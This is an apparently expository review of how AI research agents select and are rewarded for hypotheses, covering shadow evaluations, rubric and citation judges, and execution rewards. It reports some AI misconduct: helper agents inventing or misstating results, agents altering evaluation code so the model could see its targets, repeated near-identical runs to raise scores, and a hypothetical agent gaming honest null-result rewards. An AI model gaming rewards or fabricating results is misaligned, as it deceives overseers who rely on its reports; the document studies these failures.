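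The editors had worried that authors would neglect theory, or list so many hypotheses that one was bound to succeed. Reviewers prevented both by concentrating on the theory, the importance of the question and the link between theory and design, and by objecting to long lists of hypotheses. The journal's regular editors thought these reviews were better than average. However, nobody reviewed the same manuscripts with their results included, so the pilot cannot show how much of this was due to the format.

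Reviewers found null results harder to deal with. They repeatedly asked whether one would advance the debate, and decided that it would not for many of the rejected papers and even one of the accepted ones. Sometimes they found the theory so implausible that refuting it would teach nothing. In other cases a simpler theory already explained the facts, or the experiment was so loosely connected to the theory that a null result would discredit only the experiment.

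Each objection is reasonable, but a reviewer who always insists on an interesting null result is no longer judging studies by their expected value. Suppose a hypothesis has a 5% chance of being true, and testing it is worth 100 if it is true and 0 if not. This reviewer would reject the study, even though its expected value is 5, compared with 3.7 for the best study in the earlier three-study example.

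Findley and colleagues expected authors to adapt. An author could place a study between two established theories, offer a better test of a familiar one, or take the next step in a well-developed line of research, although reviewers in the pilot reacted badly to mere retests. Such studies would probably do better than a new theory that challenged the field. This would produce more of what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called normal science, steady work within an accepted framework. The four editors disagreed about whether to welcome this. Some wanted knowledge to accumulate gradually, including a catalogue of theories that had failed. Others feared that more normal science would discourage work on large questions such as inequality, migration and pandemics.

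In interviews with The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, the same editors said they suspected that compulsory results-free review would make social science more uniform. Researchers whose paper was accepted, on an experiment with images of authoritarian rulers, were relieved that their null result would still be published. But they also felt bound to the approved plan even after thinking of useful changes. An agent rewarded partly for following a plan would face the same pressure, and might ignore what it learned halfway through a study.

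The journal's regular editors were more sceptical. Ansell and Samuels (2016), in *Journal Editors and "Results-Free" Research*, described the issue as political science's first effort to publish articles based on research designs alone. They told The Monkey Cage that the journal was unlikely to repeat the experiment, and that much influential research is valuable because of how far its results challenge existing findings. Reviewers could in principle allow for this by weighting each possible result by its probability, but some admitted that strong findings made it easier to get excited about a paper.

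AI, the field in which most research agents work, has hardly any experience with Registered Reports. Gundersen, a computer scientist at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, looked at the twenty leading AI journals for a magazine column and found that none offered them. He could not make a case against the format, and he rejected the excuse that AI research is mostly theoretical, since 81% of papers at the top conferences were experimental. But he thought the format suited only experiments that test a stated hypothesis, not the exploratory work that produces hypotheses. He also argued that the extra review takes time, and that publishing a novel idea quickly matters more than evaluating it rigorously.

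Delay would be a smaller problem for agents, because a language model can review a plan in minutes. The restriction to hypothesis tests is more serious, because an agent makes many of its choices while exploring, when it decides which ideas to pursue and which to drop.

### Six days on two unpublished questions

The best evidence on how agents choose questions comes from two "shadow evaluations" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. In a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

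Kirgis and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 agents in a framework called OpenClaw and asked each to write a paper worthy of a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, and received $3,000 for model calls plus separate credit for graphics processors. One agent had to find out whether changes to a language model's weights can separate and control its personality traits. The other had to design a detector that warns when a model for tabular data is losing accuracy because new data differ from the old.

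| | Personality traits | Accuracy detector |
|---|---|---|
| Time for exploration | 42 hours planned, about 5 used | Committed to its main finding 40 hours early |
| Share of model budget spent | Just over a third | About 40% |
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall grade | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The authors found both agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents were weaker at judging when an idea deserved a better test.

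The personality agent had planned to compare three methods, but it tested one, saw some basic positive results and ignored the other two. It had also hoped to show that training a trait would change behaviour it had not trained, but dropped this claim when an early test produced a null result. The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work.

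Viet Nguyen, who graded the detector paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Nguyen agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried do not work. The null results may well have been correct, but they did not support a claim about every possible signal. The alternative method the agent recommended closely followed earlier work.

Kirgis and colleagues describe many of the tests as underpowered, meaning they had little chance of detecting a real effect. A null result from such a test is little reason to abandon an idea. If a hypothesis has an even chance of being true, and the test has a 20% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% false positive rate, the hypothesis still has a 46% chance of being true after a null result. If the test had a 90% chance of detecting the effect, that figure would be about 10%. An agent that tried six true ideas with the weaker test would get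 six null results 26% of the time. Both agents began with their most ambitious idea, so they lost their best ideas first because of weak tests.

Neither the schedule nor criticism prevented this. The agents could not start writing for 48 hours unless a second agent judged their exploration sufficient. An AI reviewer read every draft, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

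The agents' reporting was much better than their choices. When Kirgis and colleagues checked the logs and code, they found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. Helper agents invented or misstated results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. Nguyen gave the detector paper the lowest possible grade but called its honesty "commendable" and thought it sometimes overstated its limitations. Seven of the 11 colleagues who made predictions before the experiment had expected selective reporting.

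In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, by contrast, agents launched near-identical training runs in search of a higher score. They may have behaved differently because they had a number to improve, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had only a general standard of quality. But the tasks and most of the models were different too.

A third run suggests that the failures were not specific to Claude or OpenClaw. GPT-5.6 Sol, working on the detector question in OpenAI's Codex, spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It used a real dataset containing a shift, whereas the Claude agent had relied mostly on artificial shifts. But it also ran underpowered experiments and contributed nothing new. It honestly reported a negative finding.

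### Whether an early null result is reward hacking

Some collaborators on the study argued that settling early on a negative result resembles reward hacking. Kirgis and colleagues did not count it, because in this experiment they limited the term to papers that deceive the reviewer into giving a high score to a marketable but unsupported result. The agents' behavior would not meet the broader definition either, because that definition requires a high reward and their papers earned very low grades.

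Suppose an agent receives full marks for any accurate report of a competently run experiment. It could run a quick test, report the null result with a long list of limitations, and stop. If it finishes twenty of these reports in the time one thorough study takes, it earns twenty times the marks. Every report would be honest, but the agent would be earning marks for research that settles nothing.

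A stricter score for design would prevent part of this. Before the experiment, a judge can calculate whether a test is likely to detect the effect, and mark down the plan if it isn't. This would have penalized many of the tests in the shadow evaluations. An agent could still choose a narrow hypothesis because a small experiment can test it properly, and to discourage that, someone has to judge the hypothesis itself.

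The agents may also have settled early for reasons unrelated to rewards. They had to hand in a paper and could not abstain, which Kirgis and colleagues think may have encouraged the negative-results paper. The team disagreed about whether the underlying weakness was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to let go of a first approach. Two questions are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred solutions and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the researchers were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced their interpretation. People gave the agents their questions, so the experiment tested how the agents chose hypotheses and methods, not whether they could find a question worth asking.

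The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues shows that an agent can report its results honestly and still choose hypotheses badly, so training for honesty alone may not improve the choice. It cannot show that a result-blind reward causes poor taste, because they did not train the agents on one. Developers could measure the reward's effect by training two copies of one model, one on a result-blind reward and the other on verified results, and asking specialists to rate the proposals without knowing which copy wrote them.

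## Scoring proposals before the experiment is run

A developer who wants an agent to choose good questions can reward it based on a rating given to each proposal before the experiment is run, which is the term V in the reward R₂. People could supply the ratings, but training needs many thousands of them, so developers use language models. Those models need a standard for judging proposals, and researchers have tried deriving one from the content of published papers and from their citations.

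### Rubrics taken from published papers

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. To make the training data, they had a language model read published papers and pick out up to three insights from each. For each insight, the model described the problem as the researchers faced it beforehand, then listed 15 features that a valid plan must have. A second model cut each list to ten and kept the best problem from each paper. This produced 6,872 training problems from machine-learning conference papers, and the team built similar sets from medical papers and from preprints in eight quantitative subjects.

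In one problem, the task is to find a way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. The rubric includes the problem's requirement that the method be fully automatic. It also requires the method to determine when to stop revising, which the problem does not mention.

The model in training, Qwen3-30B, sees the problem but not the rubric, and writes eight plans. A frozen copy of the same model, which does see the rubric, lists each plan's weaknesses and then checks it item by item. An item counts only if the relevant part of the plan breaks none of seven general guidelines, which require it to be specific, justified and economical, among other things. The reward is

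reward = (items satisfied / items in the rubric) − penalty

where the penalty is 1 for a plan that exceeds 750 words or ignores the required format, and 0 otherwise. A plan that satisfies seven of ten items earns 0.7, or −0.3 if it is too long. The copy can teach the original because checking a plan against a list is easier than writing one without it.

Twenty-five machine-learning specialists compared plans that the model wrote for 100 problems before and after training. Nobody carried out the plans. The specialists preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and the average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. They considered its plans sounder and more likely to produce good results, but the trained model won only 44% of comparisons on clarity and 36% on feasibility.

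The grader became less reliable as training went on. After about 120 steps, its scores were still rising, but scores from a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, were no longer rising as fast. The plans had begun to include unnecessary details that may have wrongly raised the weaker grader's scores. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version of the model from step 100. A developer training the strongest available model would have no stronger grader for this check, and Goel and colleagues say human experts would have to do it.

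A research-plan reward of this kind mostly measures D, the quality of the design. The model is given the research problem, and Goel and colleagues explicitly leave judgements of novelty and value to the people who set the task. A model trained this way could learn to write an excellent plan for testing whether a diet cures a disease without learning that the question is a poor one. The rubrics also contain hindsight. Although the instructions ruled out items about specific numerical results, the required features come from a finished paper, and selective conferences mostly accept methods that worked. A plan that takes a different but equally sensible approach may lose marks for not resembling the one that succeeded.

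Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, gave their model more choice. It received only the title of a grant from the US National Science Foundation and had to decide what to propose. The reward was

R = (P + F + Q) / 3

where P measures distance from earlier work, F feasibility and Q relevance to the title. P and Q are averages over the ideas in the proposal, while F is the score of its least feasible phase. Training raised the proposals' predicted impact by up to 32 percentage points. But none of the three terms measures how likely the central hypothesis is to be true. An original, relevant and practicable test of a hopeless idea could earn nearly full marks.

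### A judge trained on citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* uses a method called Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback, which rewards the idea as well as the plan. The researchers started with 2.1 million preprints posted through the end of 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. They kept a pair if the more cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

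A model called Scientific Judge reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, reasons about them, and predicts which paper has more citations. It receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if not. In testing, an answer counts only if the model picks the right paper in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the first paper would score zero.

| Accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter judge | Before training | After training |
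|---|---|---|
| Main citation test | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025, after the training period | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Main test, after training on computer science only | 69.7% | 76.4% |
| Review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

On the main test, the trained judge slightly outperformed GPT-5.4, which scored 81.6% without special training. The test pairs were easier than some in the training set because the more cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 32 more. The accuracies are therefore weak evidence of how well either model makes close decisions.

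The judge then supplies the reward for a second model, Scientific Thinker. This model reads the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and writes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every idea with every other, and idea *i* in a group of G earns its share of wins:

r_i = (1 / (G − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} s(i, j)

where s(i, j) is 1 if idea *i* beats idea *j* and 0 if it loses. With eight ideas there are 28 comparisons, and an idea that wins five of its seven earns 0.71. The average reward in every group is exactly 0.5, so the best of eight worthless ideas can earn as much as the best of eight brilliant ones. The tournament teaches the model which of its ideas to prefer, but it cannot teach it that none is worth testing.

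After training, the larger generator's ideas beat those of its untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons, and the smaller generator's in 76.5%. On papers published after the training period, the figures were 83.0% and 76.0%. When the researchers ran the tournament with a judge that had not learned from citations, the larger generator won 73.0% of comparisons on the first set of papers and 70.5% on the second. Most of its improvement therefore came from competition judged by an ordinary language model, and citation data added 8.5 and 12.5 percentage points. Against three strong language models, the larger generator's average win rate rose from 30.3% to 54.2%.

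All of these win rates come from other language models' judgments of which idea has more potential. Nobody ran the experiments, so the ideas may have become more promising, or only more likely to be picked by language models.

### What citations measure

The citation judge rates an idea before the agent has any results, but it was trained on abstracts of finished papers, which usually state what the researchers found. The judge can therefore learn that striking findings attract citations. A proposal has no findings, but Scientific Thinker has to present its ideas as a title and abstract, so it might score higher by promising an impressive result.

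The judge could also learn the preferences that result-blind review is meant to counteract. O'Mahony found that articles with more positive findings tended to be cited more, even among Registered Reports. A judge trained on citation data would probably favour tests of hypotheses that sound likely to succeed over informative tests of doubtful ones.

Citations also don't show that a finding is true. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy reported in 2021 that, in three large replication projects covering psychology, economics and general science journals, papers that failed to replicate had been cited more than those that replicated. They suggested that reviewers may accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting. The pattern may not hold in physics, which dominates the judge's training data, but it is a reason not to substitute citations for verified results.

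Popularity is another possible confounder. The citation judge became better at predicting online attention without training on it. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* treats this as evidence that the judge learned something general about scientific value, but the judge could equally have learned to recognise fashionable topics, which attract both citations and publicity. Fame and institutional prestige explain at most part of its success, because its accuracy still improved by 8 to 12 percentage points in tests that controlled for author and institution or for topic.

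Other tests of taste rely on similar data. *TastyBench* uses the rate at which a paper gathers citations, a measure its creators suspect is flawed. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, on which untrained models scored poorly, compares models' judgements with an index built from bibliographic data. Citations are useful evidence of what other researchers found worth building on, but they are worse at identifying work whose importance becomes clear only later.

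### How ratings change after the experiment

A rater who sees only a proposal has to imagine how the experiment will go. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, measured how ratings change once someone runs the experiment. They used 43 proposals that specialists had already rated, 19 written by human researchers and 24 by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All proposed new ways of prompting language models.

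Forty-three researchers chose their preferred topics, and each received a randomly selected idea from those topics. They spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out the idea and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from the AI, then wrote 181 reviews using a form similar to the original one.

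| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | After | Change | AI ideas, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the experiments and lower on every measure afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores did. With only 43 ideas, however, the human lead at the end could be due to chance.

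Ratings before and after the experiment were only weakly correlated in most cases. For the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so proposals that raters found more exciting tended to produce less exciting papers.

Even good raters can produce a weak correlation. In the earlier example, a perfect rater would give study B a value of 3.7, although each such study turns out to be worth either 10 or 1. Over many studies, though, a good rater's errors should cancel out. The actual raters' errors roughly canceled out for the human ideas, except on the overall score, but not for the AI ideas. A model trained on the original ratings would have learned to produce more of whatever made the AI proposals look better than they were.

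The changes that researchers made to the ideas explain little of the fall. In six AI projects they used an automatic evaluation instead of the planned study with human judges, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions. The main difference was in what reviewers noticed. Raters of the proposals often assumed that the method would work, and one wrote that its worth was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out." Reviewers of the finished papers also criticised missing comparisons, high computing costs and disappointing performance. A careful grader could spot missing comparisons and high computing costs in a plan, but measuring performance requires an experiment.

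The later scores are also an imperfect measure of scientific value. Reviewers marked projects down when a method failed to beat a simple alternative, and they would probably have done the same to a well-designed study with an informative null result. Some of the drop in scores may therefore reflect the usual preference for positive findings. Si and colleagues also tested a narrow range of ideas, from a model that is now several generations old.

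### How well current models judge and choose questions

Four recent tests use newer models and very different standards of good taste. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) introduced SnyderBench, which compared models' proposals for studies of American politics with published work by the political economist Jim Snyder. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals based on the literature up to 2025 with papers that appeared in 2026. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed problem in AI research and let them decide which experiments to run.

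| Test | Reference standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues: judging proposals | Researchers' preferences after discussion | Best model 60%, estimated human agreement 77% |
| Hall and Myers: study design | Graders' comparisons with Snyder's papers | Almost all frontier models of 2026 ahead |
| Hall and Myers: choice of question | The same | Models mostly behind |
| Zhong and colleagues: proposing ideas | What researchers published next | About 18% of the human level |
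| Jaffe and Sherburn: choosing experiments | Measured performance on hidden test data | Best model 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt |

The models do best when the problem is fixed. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a given score with less than half as much computing as the best human attempt, although the 95% confidence interval for its advantage runs from a factor of 1.15 to 4.37. In SnyderBench, graders found GPT-4's study designs more convincing than Snyder's only 9% of the time. They preferred the designs of almost all frontier models released in 2026 to Snyder's, but still found the models' questions less valuable overall.

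Baig and colleagues built TASTE from 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten researchers scored the proposals, with four scoring each set, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Only Anthropic's Fable 5 did better than chance, scoring 60% with maximum reasoning but 48% with little reasoning.

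Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. Given its overall score, it must have agreed with them on only about a quarter of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same prompt. Models seem to have favoured the proposal that followed the prompt more closely, although they were instructed not to. Hiding the prompt raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but the weakness matters for training because a tournament like Scientific Thinker's compares only ideas written for the same prompt, and a judge that is usually wrong about such pairs would make the generator worse.

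The human score is also less impressive because researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals, barely more than chance. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the researchers had been able to discuss the proposals and the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators replied that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

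IdeaTaste scores proposals without asking anyone for an opinion. Zhong and colleagues summarised each proposal and each 2026 paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A language model then checked similar documents for matches under each heading. Each match is weighted by −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of human papers with such a match, so rarer matches count for more. If half of all papers match a similar document on type of contribution, that match is worth one bit. A match found in only one paper in 64 is worth six bits.

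Across more than 90,000 proposals, models often found the same problems and motivations as human researchers but seldom the same approaches or plans. Giving them a map of the field or generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not close most of the gap. Several of the six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, were small or inexpensive, so stronger models may do better. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) also found that models' ideas cover a narrower range than those in human papers, even when the models start from work that probably inspired those papers.

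### Whether agreement with people is the right standard

No experiment can settle how much an answer matters, so agreement with people is a sensible standard for that, but not for how likely a hypothesis is to be true.

The disagreements in TASTE fall into similar categories. In 23% of cases, researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalise. In 21%, they gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. Experiments could settle many of the factual disputes, and careful reading would prevent the misreadings. Disagreements about weights would remain, and a developer who trains on a single preference score has to take a side in them without knowing which side it is.

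On SnyderBench, the human graders did not consistently agree on the quality of the questions. Hall and Myers wonder whether quality is a meaningful target, or whether people value a question partly because a human asked it. But the graders did not know who had written each proposal, so a preference for human questions could have affected their grades only if they guessed the source. Snyder's papers were also highly cited successes, while the models' proposals had not been selected in this way. Hall is Snyder's former student and frequent co-author, so the choice of standard was also personal.

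Scoring proposals by whether they match later papers has different weaknesses. Researchers who published in 2026 could drop ideas that had failed in early experiments, while the models had no experiments to learn from, so some of what looks like better human taste may come from having seen results. A good idea that nobody pursued would also count as a failure to match. To check for this, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing their origin. Proposals that matched no human paper received the lowest ratings, and AI proposals as a whole trailed human papers most on expected success. This suggests that most of the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities, but the experts also judged them without running the experiments. If these experts were as generous to AI proposals as the original raters in the study by Si and colleagues,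 the true gap is larger.

### What advance ratings can supply

An agent can learn what people value from advance ratings, which can also give credit to long shots. A short record of results does neither well. Advance ratings can also catch weak plans quickly. A model can check for a missing comparison or an underpowered test in minutes, whereas the researchers in the execution study needed about 100 hours to find out how an idea performed.

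Random errors in the ratings do limited harm. Suppose each rating is a proposal's true value plus a random error, and the errors have the same spread as the true values. The top-rated of 1,000 proposals would then have a true value 2.3 standard deviations above the mean on average, compared with 3.2 if the ratings had no errors.

Systematic errors do more damage. If a rater consistently overvalues ambitious plans with many components, as the frozen rubric grader may have done, training teaches the agent to write more of them. Adding raters does not help if they share the mistake, and discussion may not help either. Discussion brought the researchers in TASTE closer to agreement, but no experiment showed whether their judgments had become more accurate.

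In both training methods, the grader or judge stayed the same while the agent learned to satisfy it. Nobody tested the ideas, so no failed experiment could correct the grader's or judge's standards, as with the judge who overrated the diet study. Si and colleagues suggest training raters on the outcomes of past experiments. This would correct the raters' mistaken beliefs about what works, and people would still decide what matters.

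## Learning from the results of experiments

The most direct way to teach an agent which ideas work is to run its ideas and reward it for the results. An execution reward is the measured performance of an idea once a person or a program has implemented and run it. Developers can also use results less directly, by showing an agent the records of past experiments or by training a judge on them. Those results can then influence which hypotheses an agent chooses without developers rewarding any agent for its own findings.

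### Paying for measured performance

Execution rewards require a system that can test hundreds of ideas without human help. Si and colleagues built one in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. For each idea, a language model writes ten candidate edits to a fixed codebase and gets two chances to repair any edit that does not fit. The system takes the first edit that fits, finds free graphics processors, runs the experiment and stores the score.

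The system was used for two research problems. The first, described in an earlier section, was to find faster ways to train a small language model. The second was to improve GRPO itself for teaching a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. Standard GRPO reached an accuracy of 48.0%.

The search prompts asked for both variants of successful ideas and entirely new ideas, with the share of new ones shrinking over time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 69.4% in the second round after the first batch by removing two standard components of GRPO and then tuning the numerical settings. The best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem reached 68.8%. The lead over the student means little, because 69.4% is the highest score among 500 ideas, but selection alone could hardly explain a gain of 21 points over the baseline. On the other problem, the search's best training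 time was 19.7 minutes, far behind the human record of 2.1 minutes. Only Claude 4.5 Opus kept improving over many rounds.

Si and colleagues also used the same scores as rewards to train the weights of another model, Qwen3-30B. In each round, the model proposed 256 ideas for improving GRPO or 128 ideas for faster training. The reward was accuracy for the GRPO ideas and 1/loss for the faster-training ideas, where loss measures how badly the trained model predicts text. Ideas that failed to run received a reward of zero.

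The average reward rose on both problems, from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. The best idea per round did not improve. On the second problem, the model converged on two simple changes, replacing one kind of normalisation layer with another and averaging saved versions of the trained model. These two changes accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas at the start and 119 by the end. The model also reasoned less before each proposal, probably because ideas that followed long reasoning were more complex and failed to run more often.

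Much of the increase in average reward may have come from fewer failed runs. Each failure counted as zero, so even after training, the average accuracy was 34.3%, below the unchanged method's 48.0%. If every successful run had only matched the unchanged method, an increase in the share of successful runs from 53% to 71% would have produced the whole gain.

### Why the average discourages long shots

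The reward for faster training left almost no reason to be ambitious. The baseline's loss was 3.255, which gives a reward of 0.307. The best idea from the whole search had a loss of 3.141 and would have earned 0.318. An agent attempting an idea that good would earn more on average than by repeating the baseline only if the attempt ran successfully over 96% of the time.

Even if developers rescale the reward to count only improvement over the baseline, a reward based on average performance can favour safe ideas over long shots. Suppose a safe idea always improves accuracy by 1 point, while a long shot has a 5% chance of improving it by 15 points and otherwise changes nothing. The average improvements are 1 and 0.75 points, so training favours the safe idea. But a laboratory that tests 128 different ideas and keeps the best would gain 1 point if all of them were safe and, almost certainly,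 15 if all were long shots.

Whether an agent should maximise the average value of its studies depends on how people will use the results. If each study concerns a different disease, the benefits add up, and the average is the right target. If all the studies address the same problem, only the best result matters, and the agent should accept many failures for the sake of one large success.

Si and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the loss of diversity: putting earlier ideas and results in the prompt, rewarding longer reasoning, and penalising similar ideas. They saw no clear gains in the first rounds and stopped.

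An execution reward removes the incentive to misreport results if the agent cannot change the program that scores it. The agent may still find a way to exploit the measurement. Si and colleagues saw this during early development, when models several times altered their code so that the trained model could see the text it was supposed to predict. They responded by holding the evaluation settings fixed and having the trained model predict one token, or piece of a word, at a time. They did not test whether ideas that worked on small models would work on larger ones, so an agent could earn a high reward for an idea that works only on small models.

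### Showing past results to a model

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested how much a model gains from reading past results. Their "research world model" predicts the outcome of an experiment before anyone runs it. They collected 2,653 records from nine research environments, representing 171,862 hours on H100 graphics processors. Each record describes the starting recipe, the exact change to it, and the measured gain or loss. Claude Opus 5 read the records in its prompt and predicted the effects of changes it had not seen, without any updates to its weights.

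The rank correlation between predicted and actual gains, averaged over five environments, rose from 0.506 without records to 0.774 with them. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relationship.

| Environment | Records shown | Correlation without records | With records | Better of two simple statistical methods using the same records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a small language model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
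| Pretraining a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Training on mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Training on programming | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Running a model faster | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

Records mattered more than the choice of model or the amount of reasoning. In the first environment, Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models, and the weakest with records outperformed the strongest without them. Maximum reasoning effort raised Opus 5's correlation from 0.609 to 0.648, while records raised it to 0.892 even at low effort.

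Experience also transferred between environments. For each of five pretraining environments, the model received 244 records from the other four and none from that environment. The average correlation rose from 0.628 to 0.729, but the improvement was within the margin of error in two of the five. All five environments involved training small language models of the same general type, so this result is not evidence of transfer between fields.

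Records of experiments in other environments can mislead a predictor that relies on surface similarity. For example, the experimenters tried a variant of the Muon optimiser in an environment that already used Muon. A simple method that looked up similar past experiments predicted an improvement of 0.018, because such changes had usually helped in other environments, but the variant made the result worse by 0.036. Opus 5 had predicted that it would be worse by 0.035 without seeing any records, presumably because it took into account that the recipe already contained Muon.

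Wang and colleagues tested whether better predictions lead to better choices by having the model pick three of 16 candidate experiments. They scored its choices from 0 to 1 by how well the three captured the largest gains, in the right order. With records from the same environment, the average score rose from 0.599 to 0.785. Rating 16 candidates cost about $6, compared with about $127 for a typical experiment. In a longer test of eight rounds with three experiments each, the best gain found was 15.8% larger with records from the same environment and 11.6% larger with records from other environments.

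Some of these improvements are small in practice. In the first environment, the model's choices fell short of the best available candidate by an average of 0.0028 bits per byte without records and 0.0007 with them. Repeated runs of the same recipe varied with a standard deviation of 0.0054, so although the records helped on average, luck could easily have mattered more in any single choice.

### Training a judge on outcomes

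A prompt can hold only so many records, so a developer who wants a judge to learn from thousands of them may need to train it. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from AI papers, each labeled with the idea that had won on more benchmarks. They then tested the model on 1,585 pairs containing at least one newer idea, and gave it a search tool for older papers. It picked the winner 77% of the time, compared with about 52% before training. As with Scientific Judge, an answer counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the two ideas was swapped.

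Specialists found the task hard too. On 45 pairs about language models, a majority vote of five researchers was right 22 times and the trained system was right 29 times. In a more realistic test, on then-unpublished projects from the execution study described earlier, the system correctly predicted 21 of 33 comparisons between an idea and its baseline. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this result is encouraging but weak evidence.

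*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* extended the method to 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks. A Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The test left out pairs with nearly equal scores, which would have been the hardest. On leaderboards from other areas, such as speech synthesis and molecular properties, the Qwen3 model scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5. Random guessing would again score about 25%. Much of what a judge learns from one field therefore seems not to carry over to others.

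Current models can make useful predictions without this training. In October 2026, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues tested five of them in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*. Three models proposed and implemented 288 changes to solutions for eight small machine-learning tasks. For half of these, the researchers asked for a plausible change that would make the score worse, so that the dataset would contain enough failures.

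Claude Opus 5.5 made the best predictions. It correctly predicted the direction of 82% of the changes, and its predictions shared 49% of their variance with the outcomes. Under a simple statistical model, its top-rated idea would improve on the average idea by about 70% as much as the best idea would, compared with 36% for Kimi K3, the weakest of the five. Opus 5.5's accuracy varied by task, with a shared variance of 94% for classifying toxic comments and 39% for identifying dog breeds. Each idea ran only once, so random variation between runs accounts for some of the errors.

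A forecaster who can explain only half the variation should predict less extreme values than those that occur, so the conclusion by Bansal and colleagues that every model underestimated large changes doesn't show that the predictions were too cautious. Their figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of one unit, the actual gain averaged about 0.8, which means its predictions were slightly too large. If such predictions set the reward, an agent would be rewarded for the full unit but produce a smaller gain on average.

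### A reward that ignores the agent's own result

A judge that has learned from outcomes can supply the advance rating V in the reward D + H + V. Suppose that when an agent makes its *t*-th proposal *h*_t, the judge has learned from all verified results up to that point. Call its rating J_t(*h*_t). The agent's reward is

R_t = D_t + H_t + J_t(h_t)

After the experiment, someone verifies the outcome and adds it to the records. The developers then update the judge to J_{t+1}. The outcome of experiment *t* does not appear in R_t, so the reward is result-blind.

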